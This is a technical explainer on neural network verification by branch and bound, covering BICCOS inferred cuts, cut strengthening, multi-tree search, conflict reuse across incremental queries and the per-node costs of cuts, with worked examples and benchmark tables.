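The idea of learning from closed subproblems and the form of the inequality both already existed in integer programming. In constraint programming, a "no-good" is a recorded combination of choices that cannot lead to a solution. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Shields applied this idea to MIPs in a 2006 workshop paper, *Nogood learning for mixed integer programming*. *Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (Mexi and colleagues, 2024) lists their work as one of three independent efforts, along with those of Davey and colleagues (2002) and Achterberg (2007).

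Achterberg's *Conflict analysis in mixed integer programming* (2007) observes that MIP solvers commonly discarded infeasible subproblems and the information they revealed. Zhou and colleagues made almost the same complaint about neural network verifiers in 2024. Both proposed generating valid inequalities from those subproblems.

A MIP solver can also close a subproblem when the subproblem's bound shows that it contains no solution better than the best found so far. This is closer to verification, where the bound is always compared with 0. *Information based branching* derives clauses from closed subproblems and uses them to choose branches and generate valid inequalities. It credits Chvátal (1997) with suggesting a search for the smallest possible clause for each closed subproblem. Shortening an inferred cut has the same aim.

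The inequality is a canonical cut, which Egon Balas and Robert Jeroslow studied in *Canonical Cuts on the Unit Hypercube* (1972). The possible values of U relaxed indicators form a U-dimensional cube, and each corner is a complete pattern of phases. Fixing k phases selects one face of the cube, and the canonical cut removes that face while keeping every other corner. For node 4, the cube is a square, and the line z1 + z2 = 1 separates the corner (1, 1) from the other three. Maculan, de Souza and Macambira (2005) show that these cuts correspond one to one with inequalities defined by spheres and cylinders.

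The cut and the limits 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 together define the smallest convex region containing the remaining corners, so one verified subproblem cannot give a stronger linear inequality on the indicators alone. Deriving a stronger cut requires more information, such as a proof that fixing fewer phases is enough for verification.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the connection to no-good learning. They argue that its earlier uses in neural network verification typically treat each ReLU as a true-or-false variable, which rules out repeated combinations but does not tighten the bounds of other subproblems. BICCOS is new in using bound propagation both to produce the cuts and to apply them, so the whole process can run on a GPU.

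## Shortening inferred cuts and searching several trees

At node 5 of the example's search tree, neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, so the inferred cut is z1 − z2 ≤ 0. The proof at this node doesn't depend on neuron 1's phase. With neuron 2 inactive, h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 2 in either phase, so f is still at least 0.5. The verifier can drop neuron 1 and use the shorter cut z2 ≥ 1.

BICCOS tries to shorten the cuts it infers in this way, a step Zhou and colleagues call constraint strengthening. Each neuron dropped from a cut doubles the number of phase patterns the cut excludes. The effect on the relaxation can be much larger, because a cut on k neurons removes only 1/k! of the volume of the cube formed by their indicators. That fraction is 1/2 for two neurons, 1/120 for five, and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. These fractions are only a rough guide, because relaxed optima are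 not spread evenly over the cube.

### Why the shorter cut implies the longer one

Let the longer cut use the sets Z+ and Z−, and let D+ and D− be the neurons that the shorter cut drops from each. Write S for the left-hand side of the shorter cut, which requires

S ≤ |Z+| − |D+| − 1.

The left-hand side of the longer cut is then

S + Σ_{i in D+} z_i − Σ_{i in D−} z_i ≤ (|Z+| − |D+| − 1) + |D+| − 0 = |Z+| − 1,

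which is what the longer cut requires. The only facts this uses about the dropped neurons are z ≤ 1 and z ≥ 0, so it holds for fractional indicators as well as binary ones. Zhou and colleagues prove the binary case only. The fractional case matters because the verifier applies cuts to the relaxation, where the shorter cut can replace the longer one with no loss.

The converse is false, because the point z1 = z2 = 0 satisfies z1 − z2 ≤ 0 but violates z2 ≥ 1. A point that satisfies only the longer cut must differ from the verified phases at a dropped neuron, as this one does at z1. The paper's illustration sets the dropped neurons to their verified phases, which makes the two cuts equivalent.

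### Choosing which splits to drop

A leaf with 20 fixed phases has over a million subsets of phases, far too many to test. BICCOS uses a heuristic to pick one subset:

1. Score each split by how much the lower bound rose when the search made it. The search has already computed the bounds before and after.
2. Keep every split whose multiplier (μ for an active neuron, τ for an inactive one) is positive.
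3. Among the other splits, drop those whose score is below a chosen percentile of the leaf's scores.
4. Compute the bound again with only the remaining splits, together with the cuts found so far.
5. If the bound is still at least 0, add the shorter cut. The verifier can then repeat the procedure on the smaller set.

The smaller set of phases defines a subproblem that may not be a node of the search tree. If its bound is at least 0, the subproblem is verified, and its inferred cut is sound for the same reason as any other inferred cut. A poor choice of splits wastes one bound computation but cannot make the proof unsound.

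At node 5, splitting neuron 1 left the bound at −0.5, so neuron 1 scores 0. Splitting neuron 2 then raised the bound to 0.5, so neuron 2 scores 1. With the threshold at the 50th percentile, here 0.5, the heuristic drops neuron 1. The new bound is 0.5, and the verifier adds z2 ≥ 1.

Node 4, where both neurons are active, has the same scores. Dropping neuron 1 there gives a bound of −0.5, so the shorter cut fails the check. The score is misleading because the two splits help only in combination, but the whole benefit is counted toward the second.

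However, the check succeeds if the list already contains z1 ≥ 1 from node 2. With neuron 2 fixed as active, that cut forces neuron 1 to be active as well. The bound is then 0.5, and the check gives z2 ≤ 0. Together with z2 ≥ 1 from node 5, this excludes every point and completes the proof.

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the 50th percentile. This may drop fewer than half of the splits, because the method keeps splits with positive multipliers regardless of their scores. They ran one round per leaf, and only during the first 40 iterations of branch and bound.

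### What a zero multiplier leaves out

The split multipliers of Wang and colleagues measure only how much the bound relies on the split's input constraint, such as a ≤ 0. If a multiplier is 0, the current bound doesn't use that constraint, which is some evidence that the split is unnecessary. But dropping the split also brings back the neuron's triangle relaxation, which may lower the bound.

In the example, all the multipliers at nodes 4 and 5 can be 0 at the optimum. These are the results of dropping each split without help from other cuts:

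| Leaf | Split dropped | Its multiplier | New bound | Shorter cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | neuron 1 active | 0 | 0.5 | z2 ≥ 1 |
| 5 | neuron 2 inactive | 0 | −0.5 | none |
| 4 | neuron 1 active | 0 | −0.5 | none |
| 4 | neuron 2 active | 0 | −0.5 | none |

Only one of the four splits is unnecessary, and which one cannot be determined from the multipliers. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a zero multiplier reflects only the current optimisation, so they combine it with the score and recompute the bound.

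A positive multiplier can be misleading too, because the split may still be unnecessary. In Section 1, f′ with neuron 1 active needed a positive multiplier to reach a bound of 0.5, but without the split, a lower slope of α = 0 gives the same bound. The multiplier is needed only because the split fixed the slope at 1. A verifier would never split this problem, but the same thing could happen to a neuron in a larger problem. Keeping every split with a positive multiplier may therefore leave some cuts longer than necessary.

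### Shortening with implications between phases

There are other ways to shorten a cut besides recomputing a bound. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) first collects implications between phases. It fixes each unstable neuron as active and then as inactive, and runs one fast bounding pass each time. If the pass rules out a phase, the neuron must be in the opposite phase. If the pass forces another neuron into one phase, the method records the implication.

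Neurons 4 and 5 from Section 2 give a simple example. Suppose the verifier has verified a leaf with neuron 4 active and neurons 2 and 5 inactive, which gives the cut z4 − z2 − z5 ≤ 0. Neuron 5 must be inactive whenever neuron 4 is active, so the verifier can drop neuron 5 and use z4 − z2 ≤ 0 without computing a new bound.

The implications may also show that the phases in a cut contradict each other. If each implication has a single condition, the contradiction depends on at most two of the cut's phases, so a cut of any length shrinks to one or two neurons. If the implications show no contradiction, Davis and Wu start from an empty set and add the cut's phases one at a time, beginning with those that tighten the bounds most. They run a fast bounding pass after each addition. As soon as a pass rules out the current set, that set becomes the new cut, which is at most as long as the original.

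They added the method to α,β-CROWN, where it shortens BICCOS cuts, and to Marabou, where it shortens clauses that PICID has derived from proofs. They report proving up to 34% more instances. That figure includes the effect of other uses of the implications, such as closing subproblems directly, so it does not measure the benefit of shorter cuts alone.

### Merging two cuts

Nodes 4 and 5 give the cuts z1 + z2 ≤ 1 and z1 − z2 ≤ 0. Adding them gives 2·z1 ≤ 1, or z1 ≤ 1/2. Since z1 must be 0 or 1, the verifier can round this down to

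z1 ≤ 0.

If no counterexample has neuron 1 active, whether neuron 2 is active or inactive, then neuron 1 is inactive in every counterexample. Rounding makes the merged cut, z1 ≤ 0, stronger than the original pair. For example, the point z1 = z2 = 0.5 satisfies both original cuts but violates the merged one.

Zhou and colleagues give only this example, but the same steps work for any two cuts that differ only in the phase of one neuron. If p of the shared phases are active, adding the cuts and halving the result limits the shared terms to p − 1/2, which rounds down to p − 1. The rounded inequality is the inferred cut for the shared phases alone.

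Merging the original cuts of two sibling leaves gives their parent's cut. In the example, the parent is node 3, whose own bound of −0.5 could not have produced this cut. The parent's cut is still redundant elsewhere in the same tree, as the leaves' cuts were, so merging can help there only if the verifier has first shortened the cuts. A merged cut can also help in another tree.

### Breadth-first order

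In standard branch and bound, the order in which the verifier processes subproblems does not affect the size of a completed proof, because the subproblems share no information. Zhou and colleagues note a slight preference for depth-first search, which follows one branch down before returning to the others, because it uses memory more efficiently.

The order in which subproblems are explored matters once they share cuts. BICCOS explores them breadth-first, starting with those closest to the root. These have the fewest fixed phases, so their cuts are short even if strengthening removes few neurons or none. BICCOS also finds these cuts early, when most of the search remains.

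Breadth-first order can also delay sharing between branches. In the extended network from Section 1, the cut z1 ≥ 1 reduces the tree from eleven nodes to nine only if the verifier finishes one half before it splits neuron 1 in the other. If it processes each level as one batch, it splits neuron 1 in both halves before either can produce the cut, and the tree keeps all eleven nodes. In a deep tree, an early cut can still help at many later levels, so breadth-first order may be better overall. Zhou and colleagues do not test the order separately.

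### Searching several trees first

Strengthening may fail to remove the early splits from a cut, which leaves the cut of little use in its own tree. Another tree that splits different neurons first can produce short cuts on those neurons directly. If the trees did not share cuts, the extra trees would only duplicate work, because one finished tree is enough for a proof.

In the example, one tree could split neuron 1 and a second tree could split neuron 2. The first tree verifies the case with neuron 1 inactive and gives the cut z1 ≥ 1. By symmetry, the second gives z2 ≥ 1. Each tree still has an open subproblem with a bound of −0.5, and adding only one of the cuts to the root leaves the root's bound at −0.5 too. With both cuts, the relaxation must treat both neurons as active, so h1 + h2 = 2·x1 and f ≥ 0.5, which proves the property at the root. Neither cut needs strengthening, whereas a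 single tree gets z2 ≥ 1 only by shortening the cut from node 5.

BICCOS runs this multi-tree search before the main search. It splits the same subproblem on several neurons, starting a separate tree for each, and shares cuts among all the trees. It expands the subproblems with the highest lower bounds first, since they are closest to being verified. After a short time, it keeps only the tree it has expanded most often and continues with standard branch and bound, still using the cuts from the discarded trees.

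In the experiments, the multi-tree search ran for five steps, each splitting the best 50 subproblems into 400 new ones. That is eight per subproblem, which would correspond to trying four neurons with two phases each. If each step fixes one more phase along a path, each leaf has at most five fixed phases, so even the unshortened cuts contain at most five neurons.

### How many more properties BICCOS verifies

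Zhou and colleagues ran BICCOS on the same hardware and with the same branching heuristic as their reruns of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN from Section 4. The table gives the number of verified properties, where oval22 is the set of 30 oval21 instances from the 2022 competition:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with MIP cuts | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 |
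| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 |

The gains on the two large benchmarks are modest. According to the paper's upper bounds, at most 168 of the CIFAR-100 properties and 157 of the TinyImageNet properties can hold. Within those bounds, BICCOS proved 6 of the 49 properties that β-CROWN left unproved on CIFAR-100 and 5 of the 22 on TinyImageNet. On oval22 it came close to the upper bound, which is 27 or 29 depending on which of the paper's tables is correct.

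BICCOS has several configurations. The base version uses inferred cuts with strengthening. The authors then add multi-tree search to it, and an automatic mode chooses whether to use multi-tree search, MIP cuts or both, depending on the network and the problem. The ablation study, which tests these configurations separately, gives the percentage of properties verified by each:

| Test set | β-CROWN | MIP cuts only | BICCOS base | Base with multi-tree search | Automatic mode |
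|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
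| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| cifar100-2024 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The base version beats β-CROWN on all ten sets, by 1.5 to 6.7 percentage points. No configuration in the study uses inferred cuts without strengthening, but strengthening probably accounts for most of the gain, because unshortened cuts cannot raise any bound in the tree that produced them.

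On oval22, most of the improvement comes from the MIP solver's cuts. β-CROWN verifies 20 of the 30 instances, inferred cuts alone verify 22, and MIP cuts alone verify 25. The automatic mode, which combines both kinds of cuts, verifies 26. On the two large benchmarks, by contrast, MIP cuts bring no improvement, and the base version alone matches the full BICCOS result.

The six CIFAR-10 classifiers fall between these extremes. The two kinds of cut perform within a percentage point of each other on the four CNN-A networks, while inferred cuts do better on the two CNN-B networks. The automatic mode beats both on all six, which suggests that the two kinds of cut partly complement each other.

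The evidence for multi-tree search is weak. Adding it to the base version improves the result on two sets, worsens it on four and leaves it unchanged on four. Zhou and colleagues write that it "significantly boosts performance" and cite 54.5% on CIFAR CNN-B-Adv, but their table lists that figure for the automatic mode. Multi-tree search reaches 52.5% on that network, one more image out of 200 than the base version. The automatic mode's four additional images probably come from adding MIP cuts, since it used more cuts per problem on this network than the version with multi-tree search.

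Zhou and colleagues also tested the cuts without GPU bound propagation. They ran BICCOS to collect its cuts, gave them to a MIP solver, and compared the solver with Venus, which uses dependency cuts. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster on all four benchmarks, even though Venus also splits the problem into several stronger MIPs. Because the cuts came from an earlier BICCOS run, the comparison is better evidence of their strength than of the total time a proof would take.

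## When a cut or clause helps elsewhere

A cut that is valid at a node of the search tree helps there only if it removes the point where the node's relaxation attains its minimum and raises that minimum enough to close the node or shorten the search below it.

The example's three leaf cuts show the difference when the verifier adds each one alone at the root of a new tree. Without cuts, the relaxation attains −0.5 at every input with x1 = 1, where z1 = 0.75 + x2/4 and z2 = 0.75 − x2/4.

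| Source | Cut | Removes the optimum at (1, 0) | Root bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 5 | z1 − z2 ≤ 0 | no | −0.5 |
| Node 2 | z1 ≥ 1 | yes | −0.5 |
| Node 4 | z1 + z2 ≤ 1 | yes | 0.5 |

Node 2's cut removes the optimum at (1, 0), but the relaxation attains the same value at (1, 1), where z1 is already 1. Node 4's cut removes every optimal point, because z1 + z2 is 1.5 at all of them.

The example has many optimal points because it is so symmetric. If there is only one optimal point, any cut that removes it raises the minimum, though perhaps not by much. The first two root cuts in Section 4 raised the bound from −0.5 to −0.3, which still left the root open.

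### How a relaxed point violates an inferred cut

An inferred cut forbids a combination of k literals, each stating that a particular ReLU is active or that it is inactive. In the relaxation, "neuron i is active" has the value z_i, and "neuron i is inactive" has the value 1 − z_i. The cut limits the sum of these values to k − 1, so the violation condition from Section 5 holds when their average exceeds 1 − 1/k. This threshold is 0.5 for two literals and 0.8 for five.

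If every indicator in a relaxed solution is 1/2, the sum over a cut's k literals is k/2, which exceeds k − 1 only when k = 1. The solution therefore satisfies every inferred cut with two or more literals, no matter how many cuts the verifier has collected.

Such values are not unusual. When a neuron is on the upper line of its triangle, the encoding leaves only one possible value for its indicator,

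z = (a − l)/(u − l),

which is the position of the pre-activation within its range. The indicator is 1/2 at the midpoint and comes close to 0 or 1 only near the ends. A neuron on a lower line leaves more freedom. If h = a ≥ 0, for example, z can be anything from a/u to 1, so the relaxation can choose a value that satisfies the cut.

Branching changes this because each split that makes one of the cut's literals true fixes it at 1, which leaves a shorter cut on the remaining literals. At the root, a five-literal cut has an effect only if its literals average above 0.8. After three such splits, the two free literals only have to average above 0.5. A split that makes a literal false satisfies the cut everywhere below that node, so the cut has no further effect there.

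Once k − 1 literals are true, the last one cannot exceed 0, so its neuron must take the opposite phase. SAT solvers, which search for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, use the same rule, called unit propagation. The verifier can then skip one child of the next split and everything below it.

When a cut such as z4 ≤ 0 fixes a neuron's phase, a verifier should apply that phase as if it had split the neuron, instead of relying on the cut, because GCP-CROWN can miss part of what the cut implies (Section 3).

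If the verifier considers only the indicators, relaxed cuts cannot detect any contradiction that unit propagation would miss. When unit propagation stops without a contradiction, every cut that is not yet satisfied has at least two free literals, so setting all free indicators to 1/2 satisfies them all. A full SAT search can detect more. The four cuts

z1 + z2 ≥ 1,  z1 + z2 ≤ 1,  z1 ≤ z2,  z2 ≤ z1

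exclude all four combinations of phases, but z1 = z2 = 1/2 satisfies every one of them. A SAT solver would find the contradiction by trying both values of z1.

The relaxation has a different advantage, because it combines the cuts with the network's other constraints. With z1 = z2 = 1/2, the encoding limits h1 and h2 to 1 each, so f is at least 0.5 and the proof is complete anyway. Zhou and colleagues claim this advantage over SAT-style learning, but the violation condition suggests that, until a cut's neurons are split, the advantage is mostly limited to cuts that involve few neurons.

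### The same cut without indicators

The encoding also shows what a single inferred cut requires of the activations. The constraint h ≤ u·z means that z is at least h/u, and h ≤ a − l(1 − z) means that 1 − z is at least (h − a)/(−l). Replacing each literal's value with its lower limit gives

Σ_{i in Z+} h_i/u_i + Σ_{i in Z−} (h_i − a_i)/(−l_i) ≤ k − 1.

For one cut, this loses nothing. Each neuron appears in only one literal, so the relaxation's triangle constraints allow all the literals to be at their lower limits at the same time.

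The leaf cuts then become:

- Node 2: h1 ≤ a1. Since h1 is also at least a1 and at least 0, this forces neuron 1 to be active.
- Node 4: h1 + h2 ≤ 2.
- Node 5: h1 + h2 − a2 ≤ 2.

Every term on the left is at most 1, so dropping a literal can only strengthen the inequality, as in Section 6. An active literal contributes its post-activation divided by the largest possible value. An inactive literal contributes the amount by which the ReLU raises its input, also divided by its maximum.

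The bounds l and u also matter, because looser bounds make every term smaller. If the upper bounds on a1 and a2 were both 3, node 4's cut would still be z1 + z2 ≤ 1, but it would imply h1 + h2 ≤ 3 instead of 2. The root bound with the cut would be −0.5 instead of 0.5. Recomputing l and u can therefore make an old inferred cut useful without changing it.

The version without indicators can also help bound propagation directly. For z4 ≤ 0, this version is h4 ≤ 0, which recovers the bound that GCP-CROWN missed in Section 3.

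Cuts that share indicators can exclude more points together than their separate inequalities do. The three leaf cuts together exclude every point, as Section 2 showed, but the input (1, 1), with h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and a2 = 0, satisfies all three inequalities in the list above. Node 4's inequality holds there because z2 could be 0, and node 5's holds because z2 could be 1. The separate inequalities drop the original cuts' requirement that one value of z2 work for both.

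A verifier that removes the indicators one cut at a time can therefore lose a finished proof, unless it also keeps the original cuts.

### Why root cuts can act earlier

MIP cuts do not require nearly all the phases in a list to hold. A root cut typically removes a relaxed solution before any splitting, as h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + z1 did in Section 4. An inferred cut comes from a subproblem that closed, so it may not remove any relaxed solution elsewhere.

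Root cuts also contain variables other than the indicators. Almost all the solver cuts that Zhang and colleagues counted included a network input, and most included a post-activation. Such a cut can limit a sum of activations at a particular input even when all the indicators are far from 0 and 1. Splitting a neuron changes the constant in the cut but does not necessarily make the cut hold automatically throughout the rest of the branch.

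A root cut's coefficients often depend on the bounds l and u that the solver had when it generated the cut. An inferred cut doesn't contain these bounds, so it benefits automatically when the verifier tightens them. However, root cuts can help immediately, while longer inferred cuts need several matching splits first.

Zhou and colleagues report how many subproblems each method visited and how many cuts it used. These averages cover the problems that each method verified by branching:

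| Test set | β-CROWN: subproblems | MIP cuts: subproblems | MIP cuts: cuts | Inferred cuts: subproblems | Inferred cuts: cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 | 28,559 | 353 | 18,614 | 169 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 18,271 | 603 | 26,609 | 154 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 | 17,310 | 274 | 9,804 | 163 |
| oval21 | 36,299 | 13,182 | 5,635 | 10,589 | 148 |
| cifar100-2024 | 1,886 | 1,884 | 0 | 1,465 | 129 |
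| tinyimagenet-2024 | 907 | 809 | 0 | 903 | 135 |

The inferred cuts here come from the base version of BICCOS. On oval21, about 148 of them accompanied a larger reduction in subproblems than 5,635 MIP cuts did. The MIP version verified more of the instances, and its average probably includes harder ones, so these reductions can't be used to compare the effectiveness of individual cuts.

The same effect may explain CNN-A-Mix-4, where both kinds of cut seem to enlarge the search. Both versions verified more images than β-CROWN, and a few hard images can greatly raise the average. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest that the models' complexity may limit the benefit of the cuts.

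On the two largest benchmarks, the solver contributed no cuts, which explains why GCP-CROWN and β-CROWN performed almost identically there in Section 4. Inferred cuts reduced the average number of subproblems by 22% on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on TinyImageNet, though they helped verify more properties on both.

### Carrying conflicts to a narrower query

Many analyses require a series of related verification queries. For example, a program may find the largest perturbation that a classifier tolerates by binary search over the size of the input region, with one query per step. With both inputs in [−r, r], the small network's property holds exactly when r is at most 1.25, because h1 + h2 can reach 2r.

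*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (published in March 2026) describes each query by its input region and its set of undesired outputs. A second query refines the first if it uses the same network and its input region and set of undesired outputs are each contained in the first query's. Every conflict clause from the first query is then valid for the second. Section 5 explained why clauses stay valid when the input region shrinks. They also stay valid when the set of undesired outputs shrinks, because the first query already counted all the remaining outputs as undesired.

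In the binary search, a query can therefore inherit conflicts only from queries with a larger radius. Those queries must have ended with a counterexample or a timeout, since a proof at a larger radius would have made the new query unnecessary. The useful conflicts come from branches that the verifier proved before those queries ended.

The method adds a component to the verifier Marabou that stores conflicts and applies them with the SAT solver CaDiCaL:

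1. When Marabou verifies a subproblem by bound propagation, the component records its fixed phases as a conflict, unless it has already stored a subset of them for that query.
2. Each new query comes with a list of earlier queries whose conflicts it may inherit. The component loads those conflicts into a fresh SAT solver.
3. At each node that bound propagation leaves open, the component passes all the known phases to the SAT solver. These include phases that the bounds imply, as well as those fixed by splitting.
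4. If the clauses contradict these phases, Marabou discards the node. Otherwise it applies any further phases that unit propagation implies, and then continues branching.

A clause recorded from a conflict can contain every split on the path. Such a clause has no effect in its own tree, for the reason given in Section 5, but it can still help a later query, which may split the neurons in a different order. Even if the order is the same, the clause can rule out a child before the verifier computes that child's bound.

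The first of the three test tasks was to find the robustness radius of a small fully connected network, to within 0.001, for each of 1,000 handwritten digits. The method reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35×, and raised the number of digits solved within the time limit from 160 to 185, which still left most unsolved.

The second task used input splitting on queries from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. If a query timed out, the program halved the widest input range and ran a query on each half, with a time limit 1.5 times as long. Both halves refine the original query, so they inherit all its conflicts. On the 491 queries that needed input splitting, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92×. The new version solved all 491, and the baseline solved 489.

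In the third task, the program looked for a small set of pixels that alone determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer. When an attempt fails, the program fixes more pixels, which narrows the input region, so conflicts transfer to the next query. After a successful attempt, it tests a different set of pixels, and conflicts don't transfer because neither query refines the other. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced conflicts that the program could reuse in a later query. On these 70, the average set size was 848.5 pixels without reuse and 844.2 with it. The version that reused conflicts was sometimes slightly worse for the first 20 seconds, then tended to find smaller sets sooner.

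| Task | Conflicts recorded | Nodes discarded or phases implied |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Pixel sets | 92.1 | 2.3 |

These averages per task show that the conflicts rarely had any effect. This is expected of long conflicts, which imply nothing until nearly all their literals are true. The implementation does not minimise conflicts, and the paper leaves this to future work. The shortening methods in Section 6 would be an obvious addition.

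A few effects can still save a lot of time if they occur near the root. In the radius search, 8.2 effects accompanied a saving of 82 seconds, or about 10 seconds each. The conflicts may account for only part of this saving, because the implementation can also reuse the encoded network between queries and the baseline may not have done so. A GPU verifier computes bounds much faster than Marabou, so discarding a node might save it less time.

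### When a conflict does not transfer

Outside a refinement, an old conflict can be false. Node 2's cut z1 ≥ 1 is correct on the original box because h2 is at most 2 when neuron 1 is inactive. Three small changes break it:

- **A larger region.** If both inputs can range over [−1.5, 1.5], the input (1.4, −1.5) has a1 = −0.1 and a2 = 2.9, so neuron 1 is inactive and f is −0.4.
- **A stricter property.** If the constant in f is 1.7 instead of 2.5, the input (0.9, −1) also has neuron 1 inactive, and f is −0.2.
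- **Different weights.** If a2 is 1.4·(x1 − x2), the same input (0.9, −1) has a2 = 2.66, and f is −0.16 with the original constant.

If the verifier carried all three leaf cuts over to the larger box, they would exclude every combination of phases. The verifier would then immediately report a proof, even though (1.5, 0) is a counterexample with f = −0.5.

Classical cuts, including MIP cuts from the root, also survive a change of property (Section 2):

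| Change | Classical cut | Inferred cut or conflict clause |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller input region | valid | valid |
| Subset of the undesired outputs | valid | valid |
| Other undesired outputs | valid | may fail |
| Larger input region | may fail | may fail |
| Different weights | may fail | may fail |

On a smaller region, an inferred cut can become stronger, while a classical cut keeps its old coefficients. If the box shrinks to [−0.8, 0.8], the upper bound on each pre-activation becomes 1.6, so node 4's cut now implies h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6. The root cut h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + z1 is still valid, but the solver would have to generate it again to benefit from the smaller box.

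Methods for networks whose weights change usually reuse information other than conflicts. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, the verifiers IVAN (2023) and I-IVAN (2024) reuse case splits that worked well on a related network. FANC (2022) transfers abstract bounds between approximate versions of a network. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025) guides the search on a modified network by the likelihood of finding a counterexample. Reusing splits is safe after any change to the network if the verifier computes a new bound for every subproblem, because a poor choice of splits then only slows verification.

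A verifier could treat old conflicts in the same way. It would fix the conflict's phases in the new problem, compute one bound, and keep the clause only if the bound is still at least 0. Node 2's conflict would still hold if the weights of neuron 2 grew by up to 25%, since h2 would then be at most 2.5. This check resembles the one BICCOS makes after shortening a cut, and a GPU could run it on many conflicts at once.

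## What cuts cost per node and per proof

Cuts can shrink the search tree, but they also make the bound at each node slower to compute, even at nodes where no cut has any effect. Suppose the search needs N₀ nodes without cuts, at an average time of t₀ each, and N nodes with cuts, at a time of t each. If producing the cuts takes a further time F, they save time when

N·t + F < N₀·t₀.

For example, suppose a node takes 1 millisecond without cuts and 1.5 with them, and F is 5 seconds. A proof with 5,000 nodes takes 5 seconds without cuts, which is no longer than F alone, so cuts can't speed it up. A proof with 100,000 nodes takes 100 seconds without cuts, and cuts save time if they reduce the number of nodes to about 63,000 or fewer. For much longer proofs F hardly matters, and cuts save time if they remove more than about a third of the nodes.

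The running example is too small for multi-tree search to be worthwhile. Ordinary branching computes five bounds. With two trees, the verifier computes six, for the root, two children in each tree, and then the root again with both cuts. In the extended network, ordinary branching splits the irrelevant neuron 3 first and computes eleven bounds, while two trees that split neurons 1 and 2 still need six.

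### Costs at every node

Each subproblem has its own multiplier for every cut. A backward pass multiplies these multipliers by the matrices H, G and Q, and computing the gradient takes similar multiplications in the other direction. The published GCP-CROWN and BICCOS experiments both used 20 optimisation steps per bound, so the verifier does this work 20 times at each node.

If the verifier stores the matrices in full, including the zeros, the cuts can take more computation than the network. The oval20 Base network has 3,172 hidden neurons, and the hard oval21 properties average 1,683 cuts, so the three matrices hold about 16 million coefficients. A backward pass through the network's layers needs about 0.33 million multiplications.

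Storing only the non-zero coefficients avoids most of this work. This especially helps inferred cuts, because they contain only neurons that the search has split. A list of 150 inferred cuts with 20 neurons each has 3,000 non-zero coefficients.

On the Base network, the oval20 averages in Section 4 work out to about 1.6 milliseconds per branch with MIP cuts and 0.6 without. The first figure includes start-up time, so it overstates the time per node. Even if each node did take nearly three times as long, the cuts would save time overall because they reduce the number of branches by a factor of 80.

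Cuts also use GPU memory. The Adam optimizer keeps four numbers per multiplier: its value, its gradient and two running averages. For 1,683 cuts and a batch of 1,024 subproblems, that comes to about 28 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 to 4,096 subproblems on a GPU with 24 gigabytes, so the multipliers alone would not have forced them to use smaller batches. The cut matrices and the intermediate results needed for the gradient use memory too. If the total exceeds the GPU's memory, the verifier must process fewer subproblems at a time.

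### Costs of producing the cuts

BICCOS computes one more bound to shorten an inferred cut. A finished tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves, so checking every leaf once increases the number of bounds by about half. The example's five-node tree would need three extra bounds.

Zhou and colleagues measured a total of about 3 to 20 seconds for this step on hard instances, which run for a few hundred branch-and-bound iterations. With that measurement, they say the step runs in every iteration, but their listed settings restrict it to the first 40, so it is unclear which setting the measurement reflects.

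Multi-tree search took a further 2 to 10 seconds. With the published settings it can create up to 2,000 subproblems, more than twice the 907 that β-CROWN needed on average for the TinyImageNet proofs that required branching. On four test sets, the base version of BICCOS verified the same percentage of properties with and without multi-tree search, which makes the averages easier to compare:

| Test set | Time without | Time with | Subproblems without | Subproblems with |
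|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 5.61 s | 8.86 s | 3,331 | 3,543 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 4.88 s | 5.01 s | 18,614 | 20,134 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 6.69 s | 7.88 s | 11,832 | 12,238 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 13.85 s | 17.81 s | 903 | 897 |

The average time rose on all four. The number of subproblems rose on three and hardly changed on the fourth, so multi-tree search did not pay for itself on these sets. (Equal percentages do not guarantee that both versions verified the same images.)

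The MIP solver runs on the CPU while bound propagation runs on the GPU, so most of the solver's work does not add to the elapsed time. Zhou and colleagues still estimate an overhead of a few seconds for calling the solver and retrieving its results. The CIFAR-100 benchmark gives an independent check on this estimate. The solver produced no cuts there and GCP-CROWN's search was nearly identical to β-CROWN's, so most of the 3.8 seconds that GCP-CROWN added to the average time (Section 4) is probably the solver's overhead.

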